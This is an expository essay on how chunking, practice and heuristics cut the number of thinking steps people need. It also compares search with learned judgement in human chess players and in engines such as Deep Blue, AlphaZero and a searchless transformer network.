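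The new rule doesn't work for any other sum. Taatgen and Lee note that Soar could learn a general rule from the same example and then add any three numbers in one step, which people can't do even after long practice. ACT-R's narrow rules are closer to human learning, but each sum needs its own rule, and the digits 1 to 9 alone make 729 ordered sets of three. Taatgen and Lee expect people to learn rules only for the sums they meet often, which probably include 1 + 2 + 3 but not 9 + 3 + 4.

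### How fast practice removes steps

Practice helps a great deal at first and then less and less. For many years psychologists described this with the power law of practice:

T = a·P^(−b)

Here T is the time a task takes, P is the number of times the person has done it, a is the time on the first attempt, and b sets how quickly the person improves. If a is 100 seconds and b is 0.5, the task takes 50 seconds on the fourth attempt, 25 on the sixteenth and 12.5 on the sixty-fourth. Each further halving of the time takes four times as much practice.

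Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, explained the curve with a model of an experiment in which a person sits in front of ten lights and ten buttons and presses the buttons for whichever lights are on. There are 1,023 possible displays. The person's response times followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials. The model begins by handling the lights one at a time and gradually learns chunks that cover several at once. Each trial takes 13 cycles plus 31 for every chunk used. A display with five lights on takes 168 cycles if the model handles each light separately, but 44 if it has a chunk for all five.

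The model improves more slowly over time because large patterns seldom recur. If the displays are random, any given pair of lights is on together in about a quarter of them, so a chunk for that pair is soon useful, while a chunk for one complete display is useful only about once in a thousand trials.

Measured learning curves often include a lower limit as well, because no amount of practice brings the time to zero. *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy* reports a study in which children completed 20 versions of a puzzle laid out as a matrix. Their median time, in seconds, followed

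T = 45 + 95.6·P^(−0.86)

This gives about 141 seconds for the first matrix, 58 for the tenth and 52 for the twentieth.

Group curves like this one can misrepresent the people in the group. Suppose two learners each start 100 seconds above their best possible time. On every trial, one cuts the remaining excess by half and the other cuts it by 5%. Each improves at a constant rate, so each follows an exponential curve. Their average excess falls by 27.5% on the first trial but by only about 5% on the eleventh, because by then the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain. Improvement in the average therefore slows much as it would under a power law, though neither learner follows one.

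Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, tested whether averaging people's times had misled earlier researchers. They took 17 sets of data on tasks such as mental arithmetic, memory search and typing sequences of keys. Instead of averaging, they fitted a curve to each person and used the rest of the group's data to steady the estimates. They compared power and exponential curves, each with and without a period of slow improvement at the start. An exponential curve predicted the data best in 15 of the 17 sets, and in 11 of those it was the version with a slow start. A power law with a slow start predicted best in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, and the standard power law was not the best in any set.

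Predictions depend heavily on the choice of curve. For one person learning a complex sequence of key presses, the exponential curve predicts an eventual time of 1.71 seconds, while the power law predicts 0.11 seconds, which is implausibly short.

Rosenbloom and Newell took the power law as evidence for their theory because their model reproduced it. Evans and colleagues' result weakens this argument, but the idea that practice removes steps doesn't depend on the exact curve. Data from the psychologist Timothy Rickard, which Evans and colleagues also analysed, support it more directly. Rickard had people check sums such as F + 9 = O, meaning that O comes nine letters after F. At first they had to count through the alphabet. In 71% of the practice records, the time for an item later dropped suddenly, as it would if the person had stopped counting and started remembering the answer. In about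 half of the records, the person was still occasionally slow after the drop, probably because they had gone back to counting.

### What chunking costs

Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that reaching a high level in chess takes about 10,000 hours of practice, or ten years. Storing the patterns can account for only a small part of that time. At CHREST's rate of eight seconds per chunk, learning 50,000 chunks would take about 111 hours, and learning 300,000 would take about 667. Players presumably spend the rest of the time encountering the patterns in enough games and learning what to do when they appear.

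The resulting skill is narrow. Studies reviewed by Gobet and Simon found that chess players had no general mental advantage over other people. In a 1927 study, top masters did better than a comparison group only on tests that used chess material. The children who practised matrices were limited in the same way, but less so. When they were given a matrix with new items after the twentieth, their median time rose from about 52 seconds to 118, much closer to their starting time. They needed 89 seconds for the next one, so some of what they had learned carried over.

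A chunk can also give a wrong answer when a situation only looks familiar. Taatgen and Lee's model of an air traffic control game can make this mistake. After landing a DC-10 plane successfully on the short runway, the model can learn a rule that sends every DC-10 there, even though that runway is safe for DC-10s only in some weather. Taatgen and Lee attribute the mistake to the model's strategy of repeating whatever worked in a similar case.

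Psychologists call a related error in people the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps someone from finding a better one. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of experts and novices as they solved problems that contained both a familiar move and a better one elsewhere on the board. When the familiar move was good but not the best, some experts chose it and kept looking at it throughout the problem, while those who found the better move gradually looked away from the familiar one. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it. Experts evidently check a familiar move well enough to reject a blunder, but may stop searching once they see that the move is good.

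## Heuristics: how people decide what not to compute

Chunks and heuristics both reduce N, the number of steps, and people often use them together. A chunk stores work that someone has already done, so an adult who remembers that 6 and 7 make 13 has the same answer that counting would give. A heuristic leaves some of the work out. A shopper who rounds every price to the nearest dollar gets a quick total for the basket, but the total can be wrong even if the shopper makes no mistake, because rounding skips adding up the cents.

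Psychologists disagree about why people rely on heuristics, and the answer affects whether a faster thinker would still need them. If heuristics only make up for slow thinking, a fast enough thinker could give them up, but if leaving information out sometimes makes an answer more accurate, even an infinitely fast thinker should keep some.

### Stopping at good enough

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people know every option, can rank every outcome and work out which choice is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do, or could, make such calculations when a choice is complex. He proposed that a person sets an aspiration level, the least they will accept, and takes the first option that reaches it. He later called this satisficing.

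In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory can make sense because offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller therefore has to choose the lowest price to accept. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller $200.

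| Lowest price the seller accepts | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Cost of waiting | What the seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 2 | $17,500 | $400 | $17,100 |
| $18,000 | 5 | $19,000 | $1,000 | $18,000 |
| $19,000 | 10 | $19,500 | $2,000 | $17,500 |

The best acceptance price here is $18,000. If waiting for each offer cost only $50, the best price would rise to $19,000, but it stays below $20,000 as long as waiting costs anything. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) report a proof that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

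Simon also tried the idea on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal variations, and a machine checking a billion a second would need some 32 million years to check them all. Simon instead looked for a move that might lead to a clearly won position and then tried the opponent's replies to that move. He went on to another move only if a reply spoiled the first. This left fewer than 100 variations to examine. The method works only if the player can recognise a won position long before checkmate, which requires stored patterns. It also does not guarantee that the move is the best one or that a satisfactory move exists.

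### Quick substitutes and their errors

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people make hard judgements with fast strategies that go wrong in predictable ways. For instance, people may judge how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind. This is much quicker than counting cases, but it makes memorable events such as plane crashes seem more common than they are. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people's numerical estimates stay too close to their first guess, which is called the anchoring bias.

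A careful calculation and a good heuristic usually give the same answer, so a researcher can tell them apart only where the heuristic fails. This makes errors useful evidence, but a collection of errors doesn't show how often heuristics succeed.

In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) work through a case in which a shortcut costs money. An investor will earn $100,000 this year and $200,000 next year, and must choose in which year to sell an asset for a $400,000 gain. The ordinary tax is 30% of his income plus 15% of the gain. The minimum tax is 25% of his combined income and gain above $100,000. Each year he pays whichever tax is larger.

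| Decision | Tax this year | Tax next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell this year | $100,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Sell next year | $30,000 | $125,000 | $155,000 |

To fill in this table, the investor has to work out eight tax amounts and compare them in pairs. It is much easier to notice that the ordinary tax takes 15% of the gain in either year, conclude that the timing makes no difference, and sell now. This reasoning leaves out the minimum tax and costs him $5,000.

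Akerlof and colleagues trace the difficulty to the small number of facts a person can combine at once. The investor can work around this limit by taking small steps, each of which turns one or two numbers into a single number to carry forward. Extra serial steps can therefore make up for a small working memory if there is time for them. Their model also predicts that people's mistakes will be biased in one direction. If the advantage of selling early is obvious (it frees money for other investments) and the tax cost is hard to see, investors will tend to sell too soon.

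Lieder and Griffiths have a different complaint about research on biases. Psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

### Leaving information out to be more accurate

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have spent three decades collecting cases in which simple rules match or beat methods that use all the available information. In their best-known rule, take-the-best, a person chooses between two options by checking one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable. As soon as a cue favours one option, the person chooses it and ignores the remaining cues.

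Suppose someone wants to know which of two towns has more people and uses features of the towns as cues. They have learned how reliable each cue is from 20 earlier pairs in which only one town had that feature.

| Cue | Pairs in which the town with the feature was larger | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional capital | 18 of 20 | no | no |
| Top-division football team | 16 of 20 | yes | no |
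| University | 14 of 20 | no | yes |
| Main railway station | 13 of 20 | no | yes |

Neither town is a regional capital, so the first cue doesn't help. Town A has a football team and town B doesn't, so a person using take-the-best picks A without considering the university or the station.

A fuller calculation would weigh all the cues. The football team favours A by odds of 16 to 4, or 4 to 1. The university and the station favour B by 14 to 6 and 13 to 7, which multiply to about 4.3 to 1 if the cues are independent. B then has a 52% chance of being larger.

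But if the football cue had been right in 17 of the 20 pairs instead of 16, the fuller calculation would have put A ahead with 57%. One pair of towns is enough to change the result. Take-the-best picks A either way, because it uses only the order of the cues, which stays the same.

Statisticians describe this trade-off by splitting a method's error into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

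Bias is the error a method makes on average because it leaves something out or assumes something false. Variance measures how much a method's answers would change if it had learned from a different sample. Noise is the part of the error that no method could predict.

Ignoring a weak cue can reduce the total error. Suppose the cue moves the quantity of interest 0.2 units above or below its average, while everything else scatters the observations with a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring the cue adds a squared bias of 0.2², or 0.04. Estimating its effect from n observations, half with the cue and half without, removes that bias but adds a variance of 1/n. The two errors are equal at 25 observations. With only 10, the variance is 0.1, so it is better to ignore the cue, but with 100 it falls to 0.01 and the cue is worth using.

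Take-the-best is not always more biased than weighing all the cues. If the cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues together can never outweigh an earlier one, so both methods choose the same option. Take-the-best still requires learning the order of the cues, but this may not take long. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) found that a few examples were enough for substantial progress in learning rules that use one cue, rules that go through cues in order and rules that count all cues equally.

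*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) gives another argument for stopping early. It proves that if a thinker is uncertain enough about how reliable their own evidence is, the best policy uses only a limited number of cues. Under a further condition, that policy makes the same choices as take-the-best. The proof measures success by expected free energy, which includes a penalty for becoming too committed to one view of one's own reliability. Someone who cares only about accuracy need not accept that penalty, so the bias–variance argument is more general.

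### The price of thinking longer

Lieder and Griffiths try to bring these ideas under one principle, which they call resource rationality. A person should use the heuristic h for which

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

is largest. Here u(result) is the value of the decision or belief that h leads to, t is the time h takes, and ρ is the mental resources it ties up. λ is what those resources would be worth per unit of time if the person used them for something else, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. For someone who can stop at any point, this means thinking for as long as the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time it takes.

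On this account, evolution, learning and development have already found good heuristics for most situations, much as practice builds up chunks. People therefore don't have to solve this equation before every decision, which would take more thought than most decisions deserve.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) presents a model for calculating the best point to stop thinking and choose. A person has to choose between two options, such as driving to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel. They imagine how the traffic might turn out, note which route would have been faster, repeat this a few times and choose the route that won most often. The better option turns out to be right with a probability between 50% and 100%, and each mental simulation favours it with the same probability.

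Suppose a right choice earns one point and a wrong choice loses one. Each simulation takes one second, acting on the choice takes ten seconds, and another choice always follows.

| Simulations per choice | Choices that turn out right | Seconds per choice | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 11 | 109 |
| 3 | 70% | 13 | 111 |
| 5 | 71% | 15 | 103 |
| 9 | 73% | 19 | 86 |

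Three simulations are best. At this rate of earning, two seconds are worth about 0.061 points. Going from one simulation to three takes two more seconds and adds about 0.067 points per choice. Going from three to five takes another two seconds but adds only 0.029 points.

If acting took less than about nine seconds, a single simulation would be best. Vul and colleagues found that more flexible strategies, which stop as soon as one option is far enough ahead, need about as many simulations on average. They use this to explain a pattern in people's guesses about the total baking time of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess is close to the statistically best answer, but individual guesses scatter as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. High stakes call for more thought, and Lieder and Griffiths cite studies in which people chose more carefully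 when more money was at stake.

Researchers have a lot of freedom in applying the formula because they decide which costs to include. In the house example, a seller who accepts $15,000 seems to be giving up too early if waiting is treated as free, but $15,000 is exactly the right acceptance price if each offer costs $1,250 to wait for. When a cost hasn't been measured, almost any behaviour can look like the best use of limited resources.

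In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's paper, the cognitive scientists Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that the assumed limits differ from one field to the next, with time in one and memory or attention in another. They warned that this invites "just-so" stories, explanations fitted to the facts afterwards. They would rather use one limit throughout, the amount of information the mind can hold or transmit. Lieder and Griffiths replied that the mind does have different kinds of limit, and that their method requires researchers to base the assumed limits on evidence or test them.

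The reply is sound as a rule for research, but it helps only the studies that follow it. New predictions are more convincing than explanations after the fact, and Lieder and Griffiths describe one. A computer program searched for the best strategy for choosing between bets whose payoffs stayed hidden until the player clicked on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, it found a strategy that psychologists had not described before, which is to look only at the payoffs for the likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. This combines take-the-best with satisficing, and an experiment confirmed that people use it in the situations where it is best. But people make this kind of trade-off imperfectly. In related work on planning, they achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, and about 55% of their steps agreed with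 the best strategy.

### Thinking time in 12 million chess games

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people think longer when doing so is more useful. The study analysed over 12 million games from the website Lichess, where each player has a clock and loses if it runs out. The shortest time limit was one minute per player.

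To measure the benefit of more computation, they used the chess program Stockfish. They compared the move it chose when looking only one move ahead with the move it chose when searching 15 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. The benefit was the difference in winning chances between the two moves, or zero if both searches chose the same move. In one position, the shallow search recommended capturing a pawn with the queen, but the deep search showed that this allowed a forced checkmate, so the benefit was large.

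Players thought longer when doing so had a greater benefit, at all 11 time limits. As the benefit rose from zero to 40 percentage points of winning chances, the average time per move rose by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. Each further increase in the benefit added less thinking time.

The relationship was stronger among better players at every time limit, though Russek and colleagues describe the difference as modest. Stockfish's shallow choices might resemble a strong player's first idea more than a weak player's, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a program that imitates weaker players and found the same pattern.

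Players can't know how much thinking will help until they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their real values are uncertain. This estimate predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players spent longer on positions with a high expected benefit even when their likely first choice was already the best move and the extra thought gained them nothing.

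They also measured how much using time lowered a player's chance of winning, separately from the behaviour they wanted to explain, as the just-so objection requires. To do this, they compared how often players with more and less time left went on to win from equally good positions. Each extra second spent on a move lowered the chance of winning by more than the one before, and the effect was larger when little time remained. They used these measurements to calculate how long a player should think. The calculated curves had the same general shape as those of real players, although the researchers had to choose one scaling factor to convert the program's computing time into human thinking time.

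Players matched the calculation only in part. By the calculation, they should move faster as the clock runs down, but they adjusted less than they should have and were slowest in the middle of the game. Even with the same time left and the same benefit from thinking, their speed depended on the game's time limit. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a usual pace for each kind of game, which would be a heuristic for deciding how long to think. People also respond more slowly to harder choices in many other tasks. This could explain part of the curve even if players don't weigh the benefit of thinking against the time it takes, though it would less easily explain why thinking time depends on the clock.

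### What a faster thinker should leave out

A player with ten minutes can take as many steps as someone who thinks ten times as fast but has only one minute. In Russek and colleagues' data, players with ten minutes spent about ten times as much extra time on positions where thinking was useful as players with one minute did. This suggests that people would use greater speed to compute more, though players who choose long games may differ from those who choose short ones.

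In Vul and colleagues' model, cutting the time for each simulation from a second to a tenth of a second would raise the best number of simulations per choice from three to nine. The person would then earn 150 points an hour instead of 111 and choose correctly 73% of the time instead of 70%. Most of the extra points come from finishing sooner, since the faster thinker would earn 140 an hour with only three simulations. Unlimited simulation makes sense only if thinking takes no time, and even then only 75% of choices would be right, because the traffic is partly unpredictable.

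A faster thinker should therefore use fewer heuristics, but will always need some. They should drop the investor's shortcut, since the full tax calculation takes only a handful of steps and saves $5,000. In chess, they would still have to ignore almost all variations because the number grows so quickly. Simon estimates that a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so someone a thousand times faster could check every variation only one move further for each player.

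After ten observations, a faster thinker would reach the same unreliable estimate of the weak cue's effect, only sooner, and would still do better to ignore the cue until more data came in.

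## Chess: trading speed against learned judgement

A chess programmer can double a program's speed without changing its chess knowledge, or improve that knowledge on the same hardware. Chess therefore allows something close to the bottleneck test, in which one factor improves and the other stays fixed. Researchers can't speed up a human player's neurons, but they can give players less time and measure how much worse they play.

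### How a program looks ahead

Most chess programs search a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. One move by one player is called a ply. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops after a certain number of ply and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. The simplest such function adds up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth one point and a queen nine. The program then works back to the root, assuming that each player will choose their best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

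The branching factor, b, is the number of moves the program has to examine in each position. If it can examine N positions altogether, it can look ahead about this many ply:

d = ln N / ln b

With Simon's figure of 30 possible moves per turn, a program that examines a billion positions can look about six ply ahead. Programs can look further by skipping moves that can't affect the result. If the program finds that a reply to one of its moves would win its queen, it can reject that move at once, because the other replies can't rescue it. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, finds as good a move as a full search to the same depth. It can reduce the branching factor to four or five. At 4.5, a billion positions are enough to look almost 14 ply ahead.

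Depth grows slowly with speed because N is inside a logarithm. Each extra ply takes 4.5 times as many positions, and a program that becomes twice as fast gains less than half a ply:

ln 2 / ln 4.5 ≈ 0.46

### What speed did for Deep Blue

In February 1996, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2. In May 1997, an improved version beat him 3.5–2.5. The first version examined 50 to 100 million positions a second. The figure usually given for the second is 200 million, but *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), its builders' account, reports that it reached this speed only in quiet positions. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million.

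*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) offers two explanations of Deep Blue's win. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credits brute calculation. Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata reply that doubling the machine's speed had added only a fraction of a ply to its search, while every grandmaster watching noticed that it now played differently in different kinds of position. They attribute most of the improvement to chess knowledge: a large store of openings, more accurate scoring of the positions at the end of the search, and the ability to adjust the value of a feature to suit the position. How much a bishop is worth, for instance, can depend on where the pawns stand.

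Deep Blue's builders, Campbell and colleagues, largely agree. After the 1996 match they decided that the search was good enough, and they spent most of the following year on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. One feature gives a rook partial credit for standing behind a pawn that may soon capture something and open the file. They describe this feature as critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

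The openings probably mattered less than Simon and Munakata thought. Deep Blue's hand-made opening book held only about 4,000 positions, and none of the lines prepared specially for Kasparov came up. Deep Blue also used 700,000 grandmaster games to favour moves that strong players had chosen, but the team had used that method since 1991, so it can't explain an improvement between 1996 and 1997.

A smaller version of the machine allows a rough check because it ran on 24 chess chips in both years. Before the first match, it scored 2.5 points in six games against three grandmasters, and before the second, it scored three points in four games against two others. The chips had become only about a quarter faster, which is worth 0.15 ply of search depth. Ten games against different opponents are weak evidence, but the results are consistent with the new evaluation function having made the difference.

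The improvement is easier to explain than how a machine reached Kasparov's level at all, which depended much more on speed. In the three minutes available for an average move, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions. Simon and Munakata estimate that people almost never search more than 1,000 branches. Limited to 1,000 positions, Deep Blue would have seen less than five ply ahead, and its evaluation function was almost certainly too crude to beat Kasparov at that depth. Its predecessor Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament, examined about 700,000 positions a second. Deep Blue was 180 times as fast, which by the same formula adds about 3.5 ply.

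Fast hardware also made it practical for Deep Blue to use some of its chess knowledge. In an ordinary program, each new feature slows the evaluation function, so a better function can make the program play worse. Deep Blue's engineers built the evaluation function into the chips, where it took the same time however many of its features they used.

The formula gives about 16 ply for 23 billion positions, but Deep Blue searched every line to an average of 12.2. It gave up about two ply to follow forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, much further. Campbell and colleagues estimate that the longest lines reached about 40 ply in two sample positions. They wanted a selective search because a strong human player had beaten Deep Thought in a correspondence game by looking further ahead.

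Deep Blue's 480 chips could together have examined about a billion positions a second, but the machine averaged only about an eighth of that. In alpha-beta search, the score of the first move determines how much of the others the program can skip, so Deep Blue had to finish searching the first move before handing out the rest. The processor that distributed the work was another bottleneck. Campbell and colleagues estimate that the full machine achieved only 8% to 12% of the ideal speed-up.

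### Winning with a thousandth of the positions

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, examines far fewer positions than a conventional engine and spends more computation on each. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that takes in a position, gives each move a probability and predicts the result of the game. The search follows one line at a time, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions and haven't been tried often.

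AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and a network that played at random, then trained by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network so that the move it first proposed came closer to the move the search selected, and its predicted result came closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next search more effective. This resembles how Soar learns a rule, since a conclusion that once took many steps now takes one, but AlphaZero's network can also apply what it has learned to positions it has never seen.

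Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, over 1,000 games. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, examining 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. With a thirtieth of the time, or about one position for every 30,000, it lost, as chess24 reported. In these matches, then, AlphaZero's better judgement made up for examining 10,000 times fewer positions, but not 30,000 times fewer.

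AlphaZero averaged 17 microseconds per position, however, and Stockfish 17 nanoseconds, so AlphaZero used far more than a thousandth of the computation. In the formula T = N × t, AlphaZero's N was a thousand times smaller and its t a thousand times larger, and it played better for the same T. Both programs had the same number of ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four chips designed for neural networks, which Stockfish can't use.

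The learned judgement seems to have helped most where calculation gives no clear answer. In DeepMind's own article, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that conventional engines make few obvious mistakes but can drift in positions with no concrete solution, and that AlphaZero is at its best in those positions.

### A network that doesn't look ahead

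Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, removed the search. They took ten million games from Lichess, most of them between people, and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move with one forward pass and picks the highest-scoring move. These passes can run in parallel, so the serial depth is that of a single pass.

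The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in blitz games on Lichess, which last only a few minutes. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because its training data covered about 530 million of them, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the number of possible chess positions at 10^47. The network also found the full solution to 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.3% of which started from a position in the training data.

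Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs:

| Program | Search during play | Rating in the tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's move probabilities alone | none | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero's forecasts alone | one ply | 1853 | 82.1% |
| 270-million-parameter network | none | 2299 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulated lines per move | 2502 | 95.8% |
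| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2706 | 99.1% |

Search still made play much stronger. It raised AlphaZero's rating by about 650 points over using its forecasts alone, and the searchless network remained about 400 rating points below the engine used to train it. A player rated 400 points lower can expect to win about 9% of the points available in a match.

The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was 2299, far below its 2895 against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. People tend to resign lost positions, while many programs play on, which gives the network more chances to make a mistake. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. And the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may punish more severely than people do. They did not test the network under official tournament conditions,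 and they can't rule out an opponent finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

Some of the network's failures come directly from not looking ahead. It may rate a checkmate in three moves and one in five as equally certain wins, start on the longer one, and then switch to a different plan on the next move. It can therefore fail to make progress in a won position and even draw. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move when both it and the network rated the network's top five moves as near-certain wins. The network also sees only the current position, so it can't tell when a move would produce the same position for the third time and allow a draw. The researchers added a separate check for this.

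Stockfish did the searching before the network was trained, so the network does not have to search during play. Ruoss and colleagues estimate that Stockfish's work took about 8,680 days of computing on a single machine, or nearly 24 years. This is amortization, which means doing a large computation once, during learning, so that later answers need little computation. Since Stockfish analysed 530 million positions, the network has to play more than 530 million moves, or about 13 million games at 40 moves each, before it reduces the total amount of search. The published version of the paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), concludes that a network still cannot perfectly copy Stockfish's search.

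The strongest engines of 2026 use both learned judgement and search. Stockfish kept its fast alpha-beta search but replaced its hand-written evaluation function with a small neural network. A single move changes few pieces, so the program can update most of the network's first layer instead of recomputing it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the change slowed Stockfish on one computer from about 7.5 million positions a second to 4.6 million. With Deep Blue's branching factor, that slowdown would reduce the search depth by a third of a ply. In a key position from one of AlphaZero's games, the older versions of Stockfish wrongly gave Black a slight advantage, while the newer ones rated the position equal. Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, follows AlphaZero's design.

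### Recognition and search in human players

Psychologists have long argued over whether chess skill depends more on recognition or on search. Much of the evidence comes from fast games, because recognising a pattern takes a second or so, while search can use as much time as a player has. If skill rests mainly on recognition, strong players should play almost as well when they have to hurry.

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, with much less time for each move. His results corresponded to a rating only slightly below his normal one, so they concluded that recognition mattered more than look-ahead search. But the drop was about 100 points, enough to take him from first in the world to around tenth.

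*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of 0.9. This is strong evidence that the same people play well at both speeds. But someone who searches well in three minutes probably also searches well in five seconds, so the result doesn't show that recognition accounts for 81% of skill. The correlation also doesn't measure how much worse everyone plays in blitz.

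Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that the stronger player's advantage shrinks as games get faster, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They infer that slow processes such as search matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. But faster games could also be more random for other reasons, such as slips and losses on time, and this would shrink the advantage even if strong players relied mainly on recognition.

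In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to check games between top grandmasters for blunders, meaning moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, where they had about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, where they had less than 30 seconds. Chabris and Hearst took the higher rate in rapid games as evidence that search matters more in chess than it does in theories based on recognition.

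Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Thinking time had fallen more than sixfold, but blunders had risen by only 36.5%, and he argued that the play of people who depended on search would have worsened more. The depth formula weakens this argument. With Deep Blue's branching factor, a player relying purely on search loses only 1.2 ply with a sixth of the time, and two ply with a twentieth of the time, as in blitz, so one might expect a modest decline from such a player too.

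The blunder count also depends on which program checks the games. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the same rapid games with a stronger engine and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. Gobet adds that top players lose more games through small errors than through blunders, and that a few players may have made most of the blunders.

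Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, tried to measure search directly in a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Their model scores positions by counting features such as three in a row, searches the most promising sequences of moves, and sometimes overlooks a feature. They fitted it to each person's moves to estimate how far ahead the person looked, how often they overlooked features and how well they judged positions.

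Thirty people played five sessions and gained an average of 90 Elo points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46. The players' judgement of positions got slightly worse, which reduced the gain by about seven points, and the rest of the gain is unexplained. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth also rose over their first 100 games. Their judgement improved as well, perhaps because it started at a lower level than the laboratory players' did.

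More time did not help as much as more practice. When van Opheusden and colleagues set limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, people planned further ahead with the longer limits but played no better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit of planning further ahead.

These results support search more than the chess studies do, but Gobet and Waters (2023) point out in *Searching for answers* that four-in-a-row is relatively simple. A beginner can see what matters almost at once, while chess has many patterns that take years to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect knowledge of these patterns to matter more in chess.

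Recognition and search may also be too closely connected for either side to win the argument. In a separate memory test, stronger four-in-a-row players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues think that seeing these features more clearly lets experts evaluate more positions in the same time, and so plan deeper. Gobet had already built such a connection into SEARCH, a computer model that checks for familiar patterns in every position it reaches in its search. A version with 150,000 chunks, meant to approximate a grandmaster, took 62% of the moves it considered from templates, 23% from chunks and only 15% from general heuristics. In SEARCH, patterns also provide evaluations that let the search stop sooner.

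### What each player learned from

A grandmaster examines far fewer positions than any engine that searches. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis put the number at about 100 per decision, according to VentureBeat. The table compares the number of positions each player examines in three minutes with what it needed to reach its level of play. The grandmaster's entry assumes 10,000 hours of practice, as earlier, and one new position every ten seconds.

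| Player | Learning material | Time spent learning | Positions examined in three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | perhaps 3.6 million positions | about 10,000 hours | about 100 to 1,000 |
| Deep Blue | 700,000 grandmaster games, with most feature values set by hand | years of engineering | 23 billion |
| AlphaZero | 44 million games against itself | 9 hours on about 5,000 chips | 11 million |
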